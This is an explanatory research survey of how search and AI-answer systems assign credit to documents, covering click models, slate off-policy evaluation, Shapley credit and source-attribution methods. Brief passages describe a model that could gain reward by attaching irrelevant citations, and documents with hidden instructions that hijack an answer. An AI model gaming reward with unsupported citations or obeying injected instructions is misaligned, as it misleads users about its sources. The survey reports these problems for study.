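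When the model matched the simulated users and was identifiable, the logging policy had no effect on the estimates. The researchers then made the model wrong in three ways:

- **Wrong functional form.** The users' preferences followed a curved function of the features, but the model could only learn a linear one.
- **Omitted features.** The logging policy used all 136 features in the dataset, while the model had only the first 100. A real company could have the same problem if nobody wrote down the business rules behind its old rankings.
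- **Ranking by expert labels.** The simulated engine sorted documents by the relevance grades that human experts had given them. No model can predict these grades perfectly from the features, so the engine had information that the model lacked.

In all three cases, the estimated position effects were wrong, and the errors grew as the ranking became less random. A fully random ranking left a small error, as in the example with official pages. An engine that put the most relevant documents at the bottom distorted the estimates just as much as a good engine did. So the problem is a consistent link between a document's position and whatever the model gets wrong about it, rather than the quality of the ranking as such.

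Sorting by expert labels also explains much of the decline seen in simulations. Hager and colleagues point out that earlier studies, including the one by Zhang and colleagues, sorted this way to simulate a good search engine. When Hager and colleagues replaced the labels with a neural network's predictions in their own version of the experiment, the logging policy had a much smaller effect. The decline could still occur in practice, because real rankers often use information that the next model does not have.

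They advise companies to collect some randomized data and to check whether the model's errors are related to the logging policy's choices. In the example, the check would work when official pages come first 90% of the time, because the errors are large for the rarer order. It would find nothing when official pages always come first, because the model would have no errors on those logs. Adding the missing features would fix the model, but it can weaken identifiability when there are no swaps.

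### Weighting by propensity

If the company cannot fix the model, it can reduce the logging policy's influence with *inverse-propensity weighting*. Each recorded display gets a weight of one divided by the probability that it would occur:

w(q, d, k) = 1 / π(d, k | q)

Training then minimizes the weighted average of the prediction losses:

(1/N) × Σᵢ wᵢ × lossᵢ

*N* is the number of recorded displays. When official pages come first in 90% of searches, displays in that order get a weight of 1.11 and displays in the reverse order get a weight of 10. Both orders then count equally, as if the company had randomized them. This raises the estimated share of the odds left at rank 2 from 17% to 53%.

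Joachims and colleagues instead divided by the probability that users look at a rank, which corrects for what users overlook. The weights here correct for how the ranker distributed documents across ranks, and the same idea can apply to any input that a system uses with a known probability, such as an agent's stored memories.

In the simulations, as long as the engine showed some random rankings, weighting made the estimates the same at every level of randomness, as expected. The small error from the model itself remained, because weighting cannot add a feature the model lacks.

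The weights did nothing for an engine that always used the same ranking, because every display had a propensity of 1 and therefore a weight of 1. Other placements had a propensity of 0 and no clicks to weight. The data lacked what statisticians call *positivity*, which requires every document to have some chance of appearing at the other ranks.

A tiny chance of showing the reverse order is not much better in practice. If that order appears once in a thousand searches, each such display gets a weight of 1,000, and a few accidental clicks can change the result. Hager and colleagues estimated propensities by counting displays, which is easy in a simulation with many repeated queries. They present the method mainly as evidence that they found the right mechanism, and say practical use would need better propensity estimates and less noise.

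### Real clicks from Baidu

The main public test on real clicks uses Baidu-ULTR, a dataset of more than 1.2 billion search sessions that the Chinese search company Baidu recorded in April 2022. Experts graded the results for another 7,008 searches, so researchers can train a model on clicks and compare its rankings with the experts' judgments. The dataset's creators tried four standard corrections for position bias, and none did significantly better overall than training on raw clicks.

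Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, doubted these findings, partly because a random order scored higher than every model in the original comparison. They removed placeholders, which made up about a fifth of the search results, trained better text representations, and repeated the experiments on 1.8 million sessions. The ranking score below adds up the experts' grades for the top ten search results, with more weight near the top. The prediction error measures how badly a model predicts clicks.

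| Method | Ranking score (higher is better) | Click prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6.69 | 0.944 |
| Raw clicks | 7.55 | 0.221 |
| Two-tower model | 7.64 | 0.213 |
| Weighting by how often users look at each rank | 7.44 | 0.214 |
| BM25, without clicks | 9.54 | – |

The two-tower model predicted clicks significantly better than the model trained on raw clicks, but its ranking score was not significantly higher. Weighting made the ranking significantly worse. BM25, a word-matching formula from the 1990s, beat every model trained on clicks, including models that had BM25 scores among their inputs. A training objective that compares documents instead of scoring each one alone raised the ranking score to 8.23 without correcting for position.

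Four ways of estimating position bias among Baidu's users gave similar results and showed a strong effect. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues took this agreement as a sign that identifiability was not the problem. But three of the four methods compare clicks on documents that Baidu showed at several ranks, and the researchers think Baidu probably moved those documents for reasons that the data do not record, so the estimates could share an error even though they agree.

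The poor ranking scores do not prove that the models misjudged what users wanted, either. The models learned from top-ten results, while the experts also graded documents from much further down, and only 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. Experts and users may also value different things. *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?* (2025) points out that clicks also reflect qualities such as a document's authority and attractiveness. The Baidu results do rule out using better click prediction as evidence of a better ranking by the experts' standard.

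de Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, looked for confounding directly. They trained a model to reproduce Baidu's rankings and compared its ranking of the graded documents with a random order. It had an nDCG of 0.353, against 0.317 for the random order, so Baidu's ranker did tend to put relevant documents higher. The confounding explanation therefore predicts that a two-tower model should suffer and that corrections should help.

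Neither happened. The two-tower model scored 0.375, slightly above the 0.366 from raw clicks. Randomly switching off the position score during training, which is one correction, lowered the two-tower result to 0.369, and a version of Luo and colleagues' correction lowered it to 0.366. The two-tower model also did no worse on queries that Baidu's ranker already handled well. But the estimated ranker was only a little better than random, so this is a weak test of what happens under a very good one. A model trained on the experts' grades scored 0.539. De Haan and Hager suggested that confounding might be the wrong way to understand these models and proposed studying identifiability instead, which Hager and colleagues did the following year.

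Other researchers have tried to describe user behavior better. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) estimates click propensity for whole queries rather than individual documents, again using Baidu's clicks. A team in an earlier competition reported better rankings after including the height and media type of each result. That improvement would make sense if the simpler models were missing part of what users respond to.

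### A range instead of a number

The epistemic click model of Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis keeps the multiplicative formula for clicks. It describes the range of plausible values for each rank and each document with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1, with a mean μ and a confidence ν:

value ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

With a mean of 0.5 and a confidence of 2, every number from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. With the same mean and a confidence of 100, about 95% of the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. A company could use the confidence to distinguish a document that is probably mediocre from one whose clicks provide little information.

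Training adjusts the distributions to make the recorded clicks as likely as possible, averaged over the values that each distribution allows. A straightforward version failed because multiplying so many small probabilities across a whole dataset made the calculations unstable. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis solved this by drawing 60 sets of position values and averaging over each document's relevance separately for each set. In simulations with 100,000 searches, the resulting model predicted new clicks better than a conventional one. It needed about 100 passes through the data, while the conventional model was still improving after 1,200. The researchers suspect that starting with wide distributions helps because the model does not have to begin from a specific, probably wrong guess.

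The model also predicted the total number of clicks under rankers other than the one that produced the logs. Most of its predicted ranges gave substantial probability to the true number, but a few clearly missed it. Overall, it was about as accurate as the conventional model. Adding a small bonus for wide ranges during training reduced the model's confidence with almost no loss of accuracy, but a large bonus made the ranges too wide to be useful.

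The simulated users followed the model's formula exactly, so these tests do not cover the case of a missing feature. The ranges describe uncertainty about the values in the formula, not about whether the formula is right. In the example with official pages, more clicks could narrow the range around a wrong estimate. Similarly, a model may predict ratings of AI answers very well while crediting the wrong inputs, because a mistake about one input can offset a mistake about another that usually accompanies it. A more demanding test is to move or remove an input and see whether the model still predicts how people respond.

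## Whole-page scores: recovering item effects when nothing is clicked

Search companies judge a whole page of results with numbers such as how long the user took to find something useful. Unlike a click, many of these numbers don't show which document the user chose, and neither does a thumbs-up on a written answer. The company has one score for a set of items and wants to know what each item contributed.

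*Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation* (Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) presents a widely used way to estimate the effects of single items from whole-page scores. Estimating these effects was a step towards using an old ranker's logs to predict how well a new ranker would score, before showing its pages to anyone.

### The additive assumption

Their attribution assumption is that a page's expected score is the sum of hidden effects, one for each item on it:

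V(x, s) = φₓ(1, s₁) + φₓ(2, s₂) + … + φₓ(ℓ, s_ℓ)

Here *x* is the context, such as the query and the user, and *s* is the page, whose slots 1 to ℓ hold items *s₁*, *s₂*, and so on. The effect φₓ(j, a) is what item *a* adds in slot *j*. It can depend on the query in any way, so a customs guide may help with one question and hurt with another. It cannot depend on the other items on the page.

Suppose an assistant always reads two of three documents, A, B and C, and their order doesn't matter. Answers based on A and B score 0.7 on average, those based on A and C score 0.6, and those based on B and C score 0.5. If each score is the sum of its two documents' effects, adding the three scores counts every effect twice, so the effects total half of 1.8, or 0.9. Subtracting a pair's score from 0.9 gives the effect of the document left out, which is 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, although nobody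 rated an answer based on one document.

This calculation assumes that an answer written without documents would score zero. A language model can often answer from memory, so adding an unknown baseline is more realistic. A baseline of 0.2 with effects of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 also fits all three scores, because every set has two documents, and raising the baseline by 0.2 while lowering each effect by 0.1 leaves every total unchanged. The scores therefore determine only the differences between effects: A is worth 0.1 more than B, and B is worth 0.1 more than C. That is enough to choose between documents, but not to decide whether reading any of them was worthwhile. Scores for answers based on one document, or on none, would determine the baseline and therefore each document's effect.

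### The rank condition

Whether the scores determine the effects depends on which items appeared together. We can show this in a table with a row for each set, a column for each item, and a 1 wherever the set contains the item. The baseline is part of every answer, so its column contains only 1s.

| Set | Baseline | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
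| B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Call this table *M*. Under the additive assumption, the expected scores are *M*φ, where φ lists the baseline and the three effects. If a rival list φ′ predicts the same scores, then:

M(φ − φ′) = 0

So rival explanations differ by changes that cancel out in every row, such as adding 2 to the baseline and subtracting 1 from each document's effect here. The effects are identifiable if and only if no nonzero change cancels out this way. Equivalently, the *rank* of the table must equal its number of columns, which means that no column is a linear combination of the others.

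The table above has four columns but a rank of 3. If every set has two documents, the document columns add up to twice the baseline column, however many documents and sets there are. Removing the baseline column leaves three columns and a rank of 3, so the effects are identifiable. If A and B always appear together, like the price list and the forum thread, their columns are identical and only the sum of their effects is identifiable.

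A connected graph of positions was enough for clicks, but a connected graph of documents is not enough to recover their effects from whole-set scores. Suppose the assistant reads A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. All four documents are connected, but adding 0.1 to the effects of A and C and subtracting 0.1 from those of B and D leaves every score unchanged, even if the baseline is known.

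The company can still predict the scores of some sets it has never tried. If it has scores for AB, BC and CD, the additive assumption implies that AD's score is AB − BC + CD, whatever the separate effects are. So it may be able to find the best set to show without knowing how much credit each document in it deserves.

A unique answer is also not evidence that the assumption is true. The company can test it only if the assumption predicts the score of one set from the scores of others, as it does for AD. Scores for AB, AC and BC alone cannot contradict it, because whatever those three scores are, some list of effects fits them.

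### The pseudoinverse estimator

Swaminathan and colleagues adapted a method from earlier work on choosing combinations of actions. The method is easiest to follow in an example with A, B and C, no baseline, and each pair appearing a third of the time.

1. **Give every item the whole score.** Each time a document appears, it receives the full score of its set, and each time it is absent, it receives zero. A's average is (0.7 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.433. B's is 0.4 and C's is 0.367.
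2. **Record what appeared with what.** A appears in two-thirds of the sets, in one-third with B and in one-third with C. The company can calculate these shares exactly if it knows its logging policy.
3. **Remove the other items' effects.** A's average of 0.433 must equal ⅔ of A's effect plus ⅓ of B's and ⅓ of C's. B and C give similar equations, and the solution is again 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.
4. **Add up the effects on the new pages.** The estimate of the new ranker's score is the sum of the effects of the items it would show, averaged over searches.

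In matrix form, if θ holds the averages from step 1 and Γ the shares from step 2, the effects are:

φ = Γ†θ

The symbol † stands for the *pseudoinverse*, which gives the method its name. It gives the solution to the equations if there is only one, or the solution with the smallest sum of squares if there are many. When A and B always appear together and add 0.7 between them, each gets 0.35 because of the formula, not because of anything users did.

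The estimator still works for its original purpose despite the arbitrary split. Swaminathan and colleagues proved that its prediction is right on average if scores are additive and the old ranker had some chance of showing every page the new one might choose. Predictions for such pages depend only on sums that the logs identify. But a company that read the 0.35 as document A's value could be badly wrong.

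### What additivity saves

The alternative is to apply inverse-propensity weighting to whole pages, which requires no assumption about how items combine. Suppose a page has five slots with ten candidates each, the old ranker filled the slots at random, and the new one would always show one particular page. Only about one logged page in 100,000 would match it exactly. Whole-page weighting gives each matching page a weight of 100,000 and every other page a weight of zero.

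When the logging policy fills slots independently, the pseudoinverse estimator has a simple form. Each logged score gets this weight, where μ is the old ranker's probability of putting that item in that slot and π is the new one's:

w = π(s₁)/μ(s₁) + … + π(s_ℓ)/μ(s_ℓ) − ℓ + 1

In the example, a page with no matching slots has a weight of −4, one with a single match has 6, and one with five has 46. The negative weight makes sense because the calculation is equivalent to taking the old ranker's average score and adding, for each slot, the difference between the average score of pages with the new ranker's item there and that overall average. If the old average is 0.50 and each of the five new items is associated with a gain of 0.02, the estimate for the new page is 0.60.

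Swaminathan and colleagues showed that the number of logged pages needed for a given accuracy grows roughly with the number of slots times the number of candidates. With whole-page weighting, it grows exponentially with the number of slots. Vlassis, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Control Variates for Slate Off-Policy Evaluation* that when slots are independent, the logs need to contain each item in each slot but not every combination. They also reduced the random error further. The weights should average 1, so if they average more than 1 in a sample, the method subtracts a correction. The method still relies on additivity to predict the new ranker's score.

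Swaminathan and colleagues tested their pseudoinverse estimator in 40 simulated conditions based on Bing data, and it was more accurate than whole-page weighting in all of them. A model trained to predict page scores directly sometimes did better, especially with little data, but it was less reliable. Half of the conditions used expected reciprocal rank (ERR), which assumes that users read down the page and stop once they are satisfied. This score isn't additive, because a good document at rank 1 makes the one at rank 2 less useful. The estimator was biased on ERR, as expected, but its estimates were still meaningful.

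Another test used real logs with 22,000 displays for 77 queries and two whole-page scores. One score was the time until the first click that led to a long visit, and the other combined many signs of satisfaction. Although neither score is additive, the estimator beat whole-page weighting throughout, and it beat the direct model once there was a moderate amount of data.

The most relevant experiment trained a ranker on the estimated item effects. Each page score became a set of noisy targets, one for every possible item and slot, and the ranker learned from them across many queries.

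| Ranker | nDCG, top 3 | ERR, top 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.152 | 0.096 |
| Trained on 10 million page scores | 0.421 | 0.321 |
| Trained on 800,000 expert grades | 0.438 | 0.311 |

On nDCG, the ranker trained only on page scores nearly matched the one trained on grades for single documents, and on ERR it did slightly better. So a ranker can learn about items from scores of whole sets. However, the researchers computed the page scores from expert grades, without the noise of real users, and used ten million randomly composed pages, which is more than most companies would show their users.

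### Estimators that allow interactions

One way to relax the assumption is to give pairs of items their own effects. Chaudhari, Arbour and colleagues (2023) describe this extension, and a further one to larger groups, in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation for Slate Recommendations*, which covers estimating the full distribution of scores instead of just the average. The number of unknowns rises quickly. Ten slots with ten candidates each have 100 item effects but 4,500 pair effects. If the groups are as large as the page, no assumption remains, but the method no longer reduces the data needed.

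Whether such effects are identifiable still depends on a rank condition. *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data* (2019) proves such a condition for a model of how people choose one item from a set, in which every item can change the appeal of every other. With *n* items, the data determine the model up to a shift if and only if a matrix built from the observed sets has rank n(n − 1) − 1. For ten items, the required rank is 89, compared with 9 for a model with one score per item.

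Kiyohara, Nomura and Saito (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation of Slate Bandit Policies via Optimizing Abstraction*, group similar pages and weight the groups instead of pages or items. The estimate is unbiased if all pages in a group have the same expected score. Their method learns the groups from the logs and allows some bias to reduce random error. In simulations with three kinds of interaction, it was more accurate than the pseudoinverse estimator across a range of page sizes. *Effective Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning in Contextual Combinatorial Bandits* (2024) reported high bias in both methods and better results with its own method, but it chose the groups at random, so it did not test the learned groups that Kiyohara, Nomura and Saito's method depends on.

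Other work keeps whole-set weighting and makes it more efficient. If a system picks five documents one after another and their order doesn't affect the score, *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) calculates the exact probability of the set across all 120 orders. This method doesn't assume that item effects are additive, but the logging policy must have some chance of producing each set of interest.

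These last methods are useful to a company that wants to compare two rankers. They don't help much with assigning credit, because a score for a group of pages, or for an unordered set, does not measure what any one item contributed.

### Two documents with the same fact

Retrieved documents often violate the additive assumption because they repeat one another. Suppose an assistant's answers score 0.2 with no documents and 0.8 with document A, document B or both. Each document adds 0.6 on its own, so the additive assumption predicts a score of 1.4 with both, which is impossible if the score is an approval rate. Adding the effects inside the S-shaped curve of the two-tower models would keep the prediction below 1, but it would still be 0.98, well above the actual 0.8.

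Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, found almost exactly this pattern. They asked questions about fictional events, so that models could not answer from memory, and another language model judged whether the answers were correct. One model tested, Llama-3.1-8B, got 2.1% of 1,900 questions right without a document, 72.6% with one, 71.9% with two copies of it, and 72.1% with five.

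Documents that state the same fact in different ways overlap only partly. Each document was enough on its own for a stronger model to answer the question. Adding a second document from another genre, such as a blog post alongside a news article, raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points to 80.8%, far less than the 70 points that the first document added. With five genres, accuracy reached 87.8%. These figures measure correctness, but users may also like an answer more when two independent sources support it.

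Such overlap is common. Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, note that collections of financial reports, legal codes and patents are highly redundant. In the benchmark that Yuan and colleagues examined, about a fifth of the questions had a key fact that also appeared outside the location listed as its source. Among questions about financial reports, 14 out of 26 did.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley credit

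*Leave-one-out* credit is the drop in the score when one item is removed from the full set:

credit(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Here *N* is the full set and *v* is the score of a set. Both redundant documents get zero credit, as the price list and the forum thread did. If a company trained its assistant to stop retrieving documents with zero credit, the assistant would drop both, and the score would fall to 0.2.

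Leave-one-out takes little compute. *AttriBoT* (2024) applies it to the probability that a model gives to its original response, which measures the model's reliance on each source, not human approval. This takes 11 passes through the model for ten sources, and the paper explores ways to reduce the compute further.

The *Shapley value* instead imagines adding the items one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each item its average contribution:

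credit(i) = average over all orders of [v(items before i, plus i) − v(items before i)]

Each redundant document adds 0.6 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so each gets 0.3. As Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, explain, this is the only rule with the following four properties:

- The credits add up to the score of the full set minus the score with no items.
- Items that always make the same difference get the same credit.
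- An item that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If a score is the sum of two others, such as one for accuracy and one for style, an item's credit is the sum of its credits for each.

The last property concerns adding scores, not items, so the Shapley value does not require the additive assumption. Calculating it exactly requires a score for every subset of the documents, or 1,024 scores for ten documents. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for a few documents.

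Patel and colleagues avoid this cost by assuming a particular kind of redundancy. A language model divides the answer into key points and scores how well each document supports each point. The value of a set is then the weighted sum of the best support for each point:

U(I) = Σⱼ wⱼ × max over i in I of vᵢⱼ

If a price list supports the price with a score of 1.0 and a forum thread supports it with 0.6, both documents cover the first 0.6 and split it equally. Only the price list covers the remaining 0.4, so it gets 0.7 and the thread gets 0.3. On one set of questions, the sources the method chose as important overlapped closely with human annotations, and the method used about 5% of the computation needed for exact Shapley values. But the language model only compares documents with the finished answer, so a document can get credit for supporting a claim that the assistant wrote from memory,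 or one that the user didn't care about.

### Why Shapley credit is a rule

Here are three pairs of documents with very different effects. In the third pair, one document might give a price in dollars and the other the exchange rate, so neither is useful alone.

| | Redundant | Additive | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Score with A alone | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
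| Score with B alone | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score with both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Leave-one-out credit, each | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shapley credit, each | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

In all three cases the two documents together raise the score by 0.6, and the Shapley credits are the same. Yet the company could drop one document in the first case without lowering the score, while dropping one in the third would remove the whole gain. Leave-one-out distinguishes the cases, but its credits add up to 0 for the redundant pair and 1.2 for the complementary pair instead of 0.6.

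In the additive case, each document's effect is 0.3, and any sensible method will find it. In the other two cases, a document's effect depends on the other document, so no single number describes it. The four scores fully determine the average effects, and Shapley credit is one way to summarize them. It may be a good way to divide a payment between publishers, but a company deciding whether to drop a document needs the leave-one-out difference, and one deciding which document to retrieve first needs the scores for each document alone.

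*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) describes Shapley credits as the effects in the additive model that best fits the scores of all subsets, when the errors for different subsets are weighted in a particular way. Choosing other weights gives other credits. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, as *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) recounts. For three copies of a document, any one of which raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8, the Shapley value gives each copy 0.2, the Banzhaf value gives each 0.15, and leave-one-out gives each zero.

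When a company fits an additive model to its logs, the weights come from the logging policy, usually without anyone choosing them. Take the redundant pair again, and suppose the assistant uses A alone in 20% of answers and B alone in another 20%. If it uses both in 50% and neither in 10%, the best-fitting effect of each document is 0.19. If it uses both in 10% and neither in 50%, the effect is 0.41, even though the documents and users are the same. Hager and colleagues found the same problem in click models, where the logging policy influences what a model learns once the model cannot fit the data.

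Yuan and colleagues observed an additive model dividing credit among copies of a fact. They used ContextCite, which removes random parts of a text and fits an additive model to the changes in the answer's probability. When the text contained copies of the key fact, the passage listed as the source got about a third of the credit that such passages got without copies. All the copies together got about as much as a single passage would. A company that ranked sources by this credit would undervalue facts because several documents state them.

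Even Shapley credit depends on how someone sets up the calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared ways of applying the supposedly unique Shapley rule to a prediction model's features and found that they give very different results. A similar choice arises with retrieved documents. When the company removes the price list, it can leave the space empty or let the search system fill it with the next document, which may be another price list. The price list's credit could be large in the first case and zero in the second. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues more generally that the game behind the calculation often doesn't match the question people want to answer.

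### What carries over from clicks

As with clicks, a company has to vary which items appear together, and even then the scores may determine the items' effects only up to a shift. The pseudoinverse estimator also uses the logging policy's probabilities, much as the weighting for click models does.

A click is evidence about one document. If a user sees ten results and clicks the third, the company has ten observations, each attached to a document and a rank. But if the user rates an answer based on ten documents, the company has one observation about all ten. The same is true of a rating for a task in which an agent used ten memories. Researchers used the examination hypothesis to separate a document's effect from the effect of its position. With a whole-set score, they also have to separate it from the effects of all the other documents. They can do this by assuming that the effects are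 additive, but that assumption is least plausible when a search system works well and returns several documents that answer the same question.

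## Cited answers: what voters reward and what the answer depended on

When an AI search system cites its sources, each citation links a sentence in the answer to a document. A company could use these links to credit a user's approval of an answer to the documents cited in it. This would work if users approved because of what those documents contributed, and if the answer depended on them. Votes and experiments give reasons to doubt both conditions.

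### What voters reward

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) published votes on such answers. Users of a public website asked a question, read answers from two anonymous models that could search the web, and chose the better one. Between March 18 and May 8, 2025, the researchers collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. About a fifth of the prompts asked for a simple fact, while most asked for things like analysis, recommendations or instructions.

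To see what voters responded to, the researchers added features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + β × d)

Here s_A and s_B are the overall strengths of the two models, and σ is the sigmoid function. The variable *d* is the normalized difference between the answers on some feature, such as length, and the coefficient β measures how strongly that difference is associated with winning. The last column of the table shows what each coefficient implies when the two models are equally strong and *d* = 1.

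| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citations that support their claim | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claim | 0.273 | 56.8% |

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim they were attached to had no significant effect. When the researchers read some of the irrelevant cases, they found invented connections, loosely related pages, and claims that subtly departed from the source. A voter would often have to open the cited page to notice these problems.

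The preference for longer answers was less than half as strong for simple factual questions, with a coefficient of 0.156. The number of citations mattered most for requests for analysis and had no significant effect when users wanted instructions or help with a problem.

The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from a much smaller sample than the others. For about 800 conversations, the researchers downloaded the cited pages and had a language model split each answer into claims and judge whether the cited page supported each one. Human experts checked only some of these judgments.

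All the coefficients are also correlations. A thorough answer may both cite more pages and win more often because it covers more of the topic. This could also explain part of the result for irrelevant citations, since an answer with more claims has more room for citations of every kind.

The effect of source type is also hard to separate from the effect of the model, because different models tend to cite different kinds of source. Perplexity's models often cited YouTube, social media and blogs, while OpenAI's tended to cite mainstream news. If a model always cited the same kind of source, it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether people liked the sources or something else about the model, just as ratings can't be used to separate the effects of two documents that always appear together. In practice, each model's sources vary somewhat, but model and source type still overlap heavily.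 When the researchers controlled jointly for length, number of citations and type of source, the models' scores moved closer together.

Votes also differ from person to person. Three experts judged 100 of the pairs and agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing. Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the user knows what the question was for, so some of the disagreement probably reflects different needs rather than careless voting.

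### Experiments that change only the citations

An experiment can avoid these problems by keeping the text of an answer fixed and changing its citations. Li and Aral (2025) did this in *Human Trust in AI Search* with a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI to nine questions on subjects such as inflation, vaccines and gun control. Some participants saw the answers with reference links, and others without.

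The links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones did. Taken separately, however, only three of the nine questions showed a significant increase.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), by contrast, found that participants trusted answers with random citations significantly less than answers with valid ones. The results may differ because a random citation looks out of place, while an invented reference can look suitable. Participants also trusted answers with one or five citations more than answers with none, but did not trust answers with five more than answers with one.

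These experiments make it likely that citations can increase approval without improving the answer. They give less support to the idea that each extra citation increases approval further, so the coefficient for the number of citations in Search Arena may partly reflect better coverage. However, both experiments measured trust in a single answer, and a user comparing two answers side by side might be more likely to count citations.

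### What a reward model would learn from these votes

Miroyan and colleagues suggest using the votes to train reward models. A reward model that learned the pattern in the table would score long answers with many citations highly and give an irrelevant citation nearly as much reward as a supporting one. If its input included only the question and the answer, it could not check the cited pages.

Predicting votes doesn't require knowing whether citations cause approval or merely accompany good coverage, but the distinction matters a great deal once the developer trains another model on the scores. That model can add citations without improving its coverage, and attaching a link to a finished sentence takes far less work than finding a page that supports it. The correlation that made citations a useful sign of quality could then disappear. Miroyan and colleagues propose combining the predicted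 votes with separate measures of accuracy and of whether citations support their claims, which would reduce the reward for this strategy.

Assigning the votes to documents would cause similar mistakes. Every document cited in a winning answer would gain credit, whether or not the model had used it. Whole types of source could also gain or lose credit for the wrong reason. Miroyan and colleagues found that citing Wikipedia was associated with losing, after accounting for the number of citations (coefficient −0.071). In some of the losing answers they read, the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old to cover recent events. One answer about sports news cited Wikipedia and lost to one that cited a news site with more recent information. A company that lowered Wikipedia's credit everywhere would also retrieve it less for questions that don't need recent information,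 such as those about the Roman Empire.

### Measuring reliance by deleting sources

Companies can measure what an answer depended on without asking users. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents an influential method for this and distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to write it. If a model misreads a price list and states the wrong price, no source supports the statement, but the price list caused it.

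ContextCite looks for causes by deleting random parts of the material the model was given:

1. **Delete sources at random.** Each source, usually a sentence, has an even chance of being left out. The method repeats this to produce, say, 32 different versions of the material.
2. **Score the original answer.** For each version, the model calculates the probability *p* of producing the answer it originally gave. It does not write a new one.
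3. **Rescale the probability.** The method converts *p* to ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, so that adding effects cannot lead to impossible probabilities.
4. **Fit an additive model.** Each source gets a weight, and the weights of the sources that remain should add up, with a constant, to the rescaled probability. A penalty on large weights pushes most of them to exactly zero.

The weights are the credits. Suppose an assistant would state the original price with a probability of 90% whenever the price list is present and 10% whenever it is absent, regardless of the other sources. The rescaled values are 2.2 and −2.2, so the price list gets a weight of about 4.4, and the customs guide gets zero. (The penalty would make the first weight slightly smaller.)

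The penalty reduces the number of deletions needed, because most statements depend on only a few sources. For one 98-sentence article, 32 deletions were enough, while removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested the method on documents with hidden instructions designed to take control of the answer. The method gave these instructions the highest weight in more than 95% of cases.

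However, the credits describe only the probability of the original words. Without the price list, a model might word the same price differently or find it elsewhere. The method also keeps the earlier part of the answer in place when it scores a later sentence. If the first sentence gives the price and a table repeats it, the model can copy the price from its own first sentence, and the table may seem to depend little on the price list. When a fact has several copies, each gets only part of the credit, as Yuan and colleagues observed.

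No step involves a user's opinion, so a sentence that made the answer worse can still get a large positive weight if it made the model more likely to write that answer.

### Faster measures of reliance

Running a model 32 extra times for every answer would be expensive for a busy search service. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a less expensive method that uses the model's *attention weights*, numbers that govern how much it draws on each earlier piece of text as it writes the next one. A model has hundreds of components called attention heads, each with its own weights. Averaging the weights across all heads gave good estimates of reliance for some models and poor ones for others.

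Their method, AT2, learns which heads to trust. The credit of source *i* is a weighted sum of the attention that the heads pay to it:

credit(i) = Σₕ θₕ × attention of head h to source i

The researchers chose the weights θₕ to predict the effects of real deletions. For each model, this took 2,000 examples with 32 deletions each, or about 64,000 runs. After that, AT2 could estimate the credits for a new answer in less than half the time of one run, and its accuracy was similar to methods that delete sources for every answer. It worked about as well when the training examples came from a different task.

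The researchers also used the credits to select the most important passages for questions that required information from two documents. Answering again from only those passages improved the answers, and AT2's selections helped more than those from the slower method with 32 deletions. But AT2 needs access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot apply it to a closed commercial system. *AttriBoT* examines another shortcut, calculating the credits with a smaller model, but smaller substitutes reproduce the original model's credits less faithfully.

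*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* makes approximate Shapley credit more accurate without extra model runs, by fitting the approximation to many subsets of the same runs and averaging the results. The researchers used this method to compare how much three open models relied on each document with how the search system ranked it. The models tended to use a document either heavily or hardly at all, and they often ignored the top-ranked document or relied mainly on a lower one. In some set-ups, such mismatches affected more than 70% of the questions, so a company cannot use a document's rank as a substitute for measuring reliance.

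### Removing, replacing and duplicating a passage

These methods estimate how a deletion affects the original wording. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) instead had the model answer again and checked whether the new answer was correct. They gave it five passages for each question and chose one to change, preferring a passage that the model reported using and that the dataset listed as necessary. They removed that passage, replaced it with one that did not support the answer, or duplicated it.

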